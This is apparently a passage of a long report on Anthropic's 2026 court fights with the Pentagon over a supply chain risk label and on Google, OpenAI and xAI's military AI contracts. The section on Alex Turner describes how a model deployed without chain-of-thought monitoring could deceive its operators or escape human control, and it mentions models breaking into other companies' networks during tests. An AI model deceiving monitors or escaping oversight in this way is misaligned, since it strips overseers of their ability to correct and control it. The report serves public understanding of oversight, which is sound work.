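Michael's complaint about "active military operations" concerned a remark by an Anthropic executive to a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), in court Anthropic submitted press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role in the 3 January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

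Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. It is also unclear whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the job, if the operation was legal, or if it was right. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael himself wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" it. The appeals court nevertheless described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions barred the use, and said the episode had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

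By early March the United States was also at war with Iran. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said people made the final decisions, but it did not name Claude. Press reports said Claude played a part in the first day's 1,000 attacks. If they are right, the armed forces were relying on Claude in a major war while the defence secretary was calling it a risk to national security. His six-month transition period allowed this. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that he was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

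Neither ban would have prevented these uses, as far as outsiders can tell. The operations took place abroad, and according to the military, people still made the final decisions. Someone who mainly objects to AI-assisted bombing would therefore have gained little if Anthropic had won its contract dispute.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, in 2010 to protect national security systems from tampered technology. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Judge Lin, together with the two social media orders. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology bought by federal agencies. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions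 under it.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 procurement security law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
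| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation. It restored the position before the orders, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by normal means.

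In August she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She noted that for two years the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, praised Claude and given the company a high security clearance. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Hegseth and Trump then attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.

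Lin also thought the government's other actions made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make no sense if he expected it to be sabotaged. In April Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

She found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition either. Congress had been worried about adversaries who secretly corrupt a system, which a company does not do by arguing openly about a contract. She wrote that, by the government's logic, an IT supplier could become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

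The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available but did not explain which ones he had considered. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, although it could have quickly corrected the mistake about remote access. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military suppliers from all business with Anthropic.

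Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give his order. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, though they agreed to hear it quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

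At the hearing in May, two of the judges focused on how unpredictable AI is. Gregory Katsas said there was a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AI safety researchers have said much the same for years. Anthropic was citing this unpredictability to argue that Claude should not kill without a person in charge, while the judges used it to support the Pentagon's decision not to have Claude at all.

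Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 law. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had treated the best-known example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a fault in a commercial version of Claude that Anthropic promptly helped fix.

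The result depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whether or not the intent is bad, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow a function. Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, thinks this reading turns a defence against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

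The majority also responded to Anthropic's evidence that it could not interfere with an installed model. It said that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point because the technology improves so quickly. The department can reject a new version it distrusts, but the old one will soon be much worse than what its rivals have.

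When considering milder measures, the judges accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. They added that "how best to balance the competing risks" was up to the president and the secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

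The wording gives each side some support. Sabotage is always hostile, which favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which favours the majority. The majority's reading is still very broad, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. It does not automatically make every lab a supply chain risk, since the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security, but it gives the secretary a great deal of freedom to choose which labs to exclude.

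In 2002 Yudkowsky wondered whether a military funder would accept an AI that might refuse to fight. Claude's refusals come from Anthropic's training, and it is not the moral being he had in mind. Even so, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The Pentagon treated the possibility of refusal as a defect in a supplier's product, and a court agreed that it could lawfully do so.

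### Where the courts really disagreed

The two rulings are partly compatible. The government had told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. Anthropic could fail to qualify as an adversary under that law and still count as "any person" under the 2018 law.

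But the courts judged the same events differently. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly. It also held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons and replied, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June.

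The order of events supports the Pentagon on the question of motive. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February and tied the threat to the contract term. Amodei published his refusal two days later. Anthropic would therefore quite likely have faced some exclusion even if it had refused in private, although its views were already in the press by then. The rest of the punishment is much harder to explain by the contract dispute, which gave neither the Treasury nor a boot maker a reason to give up Claude. Lin was reviewing those wider orders as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

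The Pentagon can currently bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in their other business.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

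*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's records describe a different kind of threat. If so, the records would support Henderson's reading, though many judges give such records little weight when they think the text is clear.

By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. If it declines, Anthropic can still appeal to the Supreme Court. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases.

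### Reactions to the refusal

Anthropic drew support from well beyond the AI safety field. Fifteen outside briefs supported it in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had warned companies about Maven in 2018, joined a brief with free speech groups. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), a former AI adviser to the Trump White House explained why he thought the conflict was dangerous.

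Anthropic's allies could support the company without agreeing with it about autonomous weapons. A trade association, for example, may fear that its own members will be next. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute filed a brief, but this is weak evidence of what they thought, since the legal questions were about procurement and free speech.

Some writers on AI safety admired Anthropic for stopping where it did. In *Claude's Custody Hearing*, the blogger segyges observed that companies' ethics usually erode slowly as they grow older and richer. Segyges thought it would have been normal for Anthropic to become "more and more complicit with worse and worse things", and that this would have been one of the worst possible outcomes. Anthropic had already made many concessions of the kind Kuipers warned about, but it gave up a large customer over its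 last two limits.

Segyges also wrote that Anthropic's earlier bargain was perhaps "a deal with the devil", though it had brought no particular consequences until then. Others, such as the Effective Altruism Forum's critic of the Palantir partnership, had objected to it from the beginning. A related complaint is that Anthropic won the safety community's support as a cautious research group and then moved towards selling models to Amazon and the military.

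These critics thought the refusal came too late to make much difference. By February 2026 Claude was already on classified networks and had reportedly been used in the capture of a foreign president. Anthropic was defending two restrictions but could not check whether they were being followed. If it had never taken the work, the Pentagon would have had no contract to rewrite, and the company would have had much less to lose.

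Defenders of Anthropic's military work can answer that the dispute forced a public argument about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that would otherwise have happened in private, if at all. The Pentagon wanted the same term from every AI supplier, so it would have made the demand anyway, perhaps of companies with no objection to it. This is a good argument for having a supplier that will refuse. It is a weaker defence of the previous two years, because Anthropic could have argued for the same limits without selling Claude to the armed forces, as academics and campaigners had done over Maven.

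The principle behind the Pentagon's case also has some support within AI safety. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that no company should be in charge of superintelligence, and Hibbard had feared in 2003 that the owners of powerful AI would choose its values. Someone who agrees with either of them may be uneasy about a chief executive setting limits on surveillance, even if the limits seem wise. But Hibbard was just as worried about governments that want AI for military power, and Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove its limits without proposing a new law to replace them.

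*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common hope that a safety-minded company will take the lead in AI and use that lead to slow down and do safety work. It lists Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a further cause for concern. The hope depends on the government letting the company slow down. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms over a disagreement about two uses of a model the Pentagon already had. A company that wanted to pause a far more powerful system, with China close behind, could expect at least as much pressure.

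## What Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term on 26 February 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted it by 23 February, OpenAI did so on the 27th, and Google two months later, all on differing terms. OpenAI published some limits and explained how it would enforce them, Google settled for a statement of intent, and xAI does not seem to have published anything.

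### Google drops its exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted from its AI Principles the list of applications it had ruled out in 2018, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson referred it to a post that did not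 mention them.

OpenAI and Dario Amodei had made much the same argument about democracies in October 2024. It gives Google a reason to accept defence work, but not a good one to drop the exclusion on surveillance, since abusive surveillance is one of the things people fear from autocracies.

Google now promised to assess, for each piece of work, "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only general, widely available technology. In 2018 it had similarly weighed benefits against risks for technologies likely to cause overall harm, but had excluded weapons entirely. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quoted a further promise of "appropriate human oversight", in line with international law and human rights.

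In the same post, Google relaxed its limits on how customers could use AI but announced stricter rules for its own most capable models. These rules included a new section on AI that deliberately undermines human control.

Nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the division, had already signed the May 2024 letter that asked its leaders to cut off military users, according to Time. After Google changed its principles, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Some also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and the new principles.

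### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In summer 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Neither side revealed much about them. The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals that went well beyond selling software.

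The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on what their next models might do. Google would also report on how America's adversaries use AI and run seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis.

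The Pentagon also wanted "risk forecasting", the labs' predictions of the dangers their future models might pose. People who defend working with the military often hope to influence it from inside in this way. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having the labs make these forecasts was a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and dwelt on arms races and speculative threats to human existence, which suited the companies. She also doubted that firms whose models had broken into other companies' networks during tests were fit to design safeguards.

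The labs have a conflict of interest, because a lab that warned against using its next model for targeting might lose a sale. But outsiders cannot easily make forecasts in their place, since only a lab knows what it is about to release. The Pentagon could ask for the labs' forecasts and pay an independent reviewer to check them.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, pointed out that the contracts mention improving models for "autonomous systems". She thought this cast doubt on the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. The phrase could also cover driverless supply trucks or software agents, so it does not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Outsiders cannot settle the question because parts of the contracts are redacted.

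### "Minimal refusal rates"

One of the released papers, an updated contract labelled P00003, contains a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). According to a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same label.

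An OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the paper was a Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government had not marked any of the papers as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the paper was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested there had been "some stray voltage or wires crossing".

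The paper is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but it does not establish whether OpenAI agreed. The request was not extraordinary, since Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less when handling classified information and had said so publicly. A low refusal rate is harmless when it lets an analyst get a summary of a report about bombs that a commercial model may refuse to write. It matters much more when the contract allows any lawful use, because refusals may then be the only remaining limit.

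### xAI signs and OpenAI follows

xAI was the first of the three to agree to classified work on the Pentagon's terms. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios on 23 February, the day before Amodei's meeting with Hegseth. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), xAI accepted "all lawful use" for its model Grok. The company did not respond to Axios's questions. Musk had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, but no public term of the agreement excludes them.

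Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal with the Pentagon late on Friday 27 February, hours after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Four days earlier, a source had told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). He later admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed".

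The next day OpenAI published three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). These prohibited using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as giving citizens "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

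### OpenAI's limit on weapons

OpenAI also published two paragraphs of the contract, which let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". They prohibit the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but they do not ban such weapons outright.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve a drone that finds and attacks artillery by itself, and does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's published red line would forbid its model from directing such a drone, but the contract clause probably would not.

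OpenAI answers that its models run only in data centres, and it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Relying on a data centre is a serious obstacle for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if nobody approves its targets, wherever the computer is. A model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates, though today's large models may be too slow for many such tasks.

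OpenAI also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. In the published text, the requirement to test autonomous systems does cite the directive by its 2023 date. But the clause on human control has no date, so the government's lawyers could argue that it means whatever policy is in force. This difference may matter because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June, three months after the deal.

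### The amendment on surveillance

The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but only as far as existing law did. US agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location records from brokers, the practice Amodei had warned about. The contract did not clearly prevent the Pentagon from using a model to analyse those records.

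Employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It explicitly covers personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

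The new limit covers the deliberate tracking of a single American, so in that respect it is broader than the ban Anthropic had sought, which covered only mass surveillance. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. An analyst might ask the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and the map could include thousands of Americans whom nobody had set out to watch. The amendment also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer might read to mean that the amendment adds nothing to those laws.

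### Can OpenAI enforce its limits?

OpenAI's claim to an advantage over Anthropic is stronger on enforcement. A court later found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI says it runs and can update its own "safety stack", the software that screens requests and answers. Its engineers and alignment researchers with security clearances are to stay involved, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

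According to The Intercept, OpenAI agreed on 27 February to embed these engineers to help the armed forces use the system as well, possibly in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Engineers who help a unit meet its deadlines may be slow to report it. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. Under Trump's June memorandum, federal contracts are to bar vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without approval, which could make the right to walk away hard to use in a war.

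### Google's agreement

Google signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The amendment gives the military access to Google's Gemini models for classified work. The main terms are public only because The Information, a technology news site, reported them.

The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the two sides' agreement that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" or mass surveillance inside the United States. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". 9to5Google adds that the company must help adjust its safety settings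 and filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee about domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any safeguard in Gemini that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

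Google defended the agreement as part of a "broad consortium" of companies that support national security. It said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Pentagon could say the same about autonomous weapons, since its own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets officials decide what is appropriate.

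Google did withdraw from one military project in February, a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It left after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This fits the distinction that Hassabis and Manyika had drawn between custom work and general technology. A reviewer can see what a drone swarm is for, but when Google supplies a general model to a classified network, there may be no particular use to review, even if an officer later asks the model to plan a swarm's attack.

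### The published limits side by side

Anthropic's former terms are in the last row for comparison.

| Company | What the known terms bar | Who interprets them | How the company could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Deliberate surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a person to decide | Largely the government, because the limits refer to law and Pentagon policy | Its own filters, cleared staff, and ending the contract |
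| Google, April 2026 | Probably nothing beyond the law; mass domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight, "should not" happen | The government; Google has no veto | No known means; Google must adjust its filters on request |
| xAI, February 2026 | Nothing known beyond the law | The government | No known means |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Disputed; the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto | The contract alone; Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude |

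On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave "lawful operational use" as the shared standard and listed no other terms. It also said that more than 1.3 million department personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months.

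Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in July to ask for the full contracts. Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording it had denied Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Any reply from Hegseth does not seem to be public. Warren also pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

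Some advocates therefore turned to Congress. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked for more openness about the labs' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before the armed forces deploy AI. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" to give the person approving an attack at least a few seconds to think. Five seconds could prevent reflexive approval but would not be enough time to check whether a building is a school.

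### A model that nobody monitors

Most criticism of these agreements concerned surveillance and killing. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, also argued that they could make advanced AI harder to control. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) expected any credible case for the safety of Google's models to rely on monitoring their "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model planning to deceive its operators might reveal the plan there, but only trained people reading the text would notice.

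Google's managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that it could send requests to the model but would not hold a copy. Turner guessed that Google would in practice install servers inside a military data centre with no connection to its own. Google would then be unable to monitor the model, and the military would by default have nobody trained to look for deception. He thought this setting would suit a model trying to escape human control, because supervision would be weak and the model would have access to powerful people and infrastructure. He hoped that the military would learn to monitor the model itself.

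This concern does not depend on anyone misusing the model, so a reader who trusts the Pentagon's intentions could still share it. It is speculative for today's models, and Turner was guessing about the servers. But the risk would grow as models improve, and terms written for a chatbot may still apply to its successors. OpenAI's promise to involve alignment researchers with security clearances partly addresses the problem if those researchers can see the model's reasoning. Google has not announced a similar arrangement.

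### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner had spent about two months trying to stop the deal. His campaign grew out of an earlier effort to end Google's cloud sales to US immigration agencies, which he began after federal officers shot and killed two people in January 2026. He did not expect mass protest to work, because he thought Google had learned to withstand it and could replace a hundred ordinary engineers. He thought the company could not easily replace Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

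About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean and others from OpenAI and Google signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 30 signatories from the two companies. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, which had previously abandoned Maven.

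Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for how Google could accept some military work. It would have allowed missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people. Dean would have appointed a review body, and Google's AI staff would have received a yearly report of any cases where executives overruled it. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy staff, but Turner says nobody finished evaluating the proposal before Google signed.

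Turner had little more success outside the company. On 25 February he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Stuart Russell chairs. According to Turner, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, and the audience voted almost unanimously by show of hands for a statement supporting Anthropic. The association promised to poll its members, but then dropped the poll and published no statement. Its interim director gave several reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give in. The office of Yoshua Bengio, who like Russell had publicly opposed autonomous weapons for years, also declined to make a statement.

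This is one participant's account, and the people he criticises may have acted in private. But it suggests that opposing a class of weapons is easier than opposing a particular government while it is threatening a company.

### The letter of April 2026

On the day Google signed, more than 560 employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reported that 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents had signed openly. The signatories wrote that rejecting "any classified workloads" was the only way to guarantee Google would not become associated with inhumane uses of AI. Turner signed although he thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place. The number of signatories reached about 1,000 within days, but Google told staff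 that it worked with the armed forces "proudly" and would continue.

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, both left because of the deal. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal and resigned in October. She objected to Google's existing contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn on humanity. The BBC spoke to several others who had left DeepMind or were about to leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts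 With Military* (2026).

Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had signed the 2018 pledge, stayed at Google when it signed the agreement. Turner argued that supplying an unrestricted model to a military that wants autonomous weapons looks like the "support" they had promised to withhold. They could answer that selling a general product is not support for each of its uses. The pledge never defined "support", so either reading is possible. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that Google's principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with his having helped to delete the list.

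Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind, and Dean left Google. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

### Why protest achieved less than in 2018

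Google's staff got the company to give up Maven in 2018 but won no binding limit in 2026, when their protest was smaller. Just under 5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, whereas the 1,000 signatures in 2026 equal about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people Google's parent company now employs. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some employees did not know about the deal or the letter because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating.

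Employees also had less leverage. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. Google's earlier crackdown on internal mailing lists had made organising harder. A strike would have interrupted Maven directly because engineers were building it for the Pentagon, but Gemini already existed, and the armed forces could use it without any particular engineer's help.

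The contract money explains little about why Google signed, since even $200 million is tiny for a company that had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. But refusing had become far riskier. Google risked losing Pentagon business when it left Maven in 2018, and by 2026 it had watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military suppliers. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had signed, as Anthropic's critics at the Pentagon no doubt would have. Each company that accepted "any lawful use" made it harder for the next to refuse. According to a New York Times report that Warren cited, officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give in too.

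Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway. He thought an early refusal by Google might still have led to a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic. That was at least possible, because OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before signing.

Protest at OpenAI achieved a more concrete result. At least one senior employee resigned, and within three days of announcing its deal the company had obtained stronger wording on surveillance. Customers were leaving at the same time, so the change cannot be credited to staff alone. OpenAI had also publicly presented the deal as a defence of Anthropic's limits, which gave critics a standard to hold it to. Google said little and signed after much of the public's anger had passed.

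DeepMind's London staff have since sought formal union recognition. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a report by WIRED. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. If the staff win, British law will require the company to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its military customers. The union would have to pressure the company into negotiating over those.
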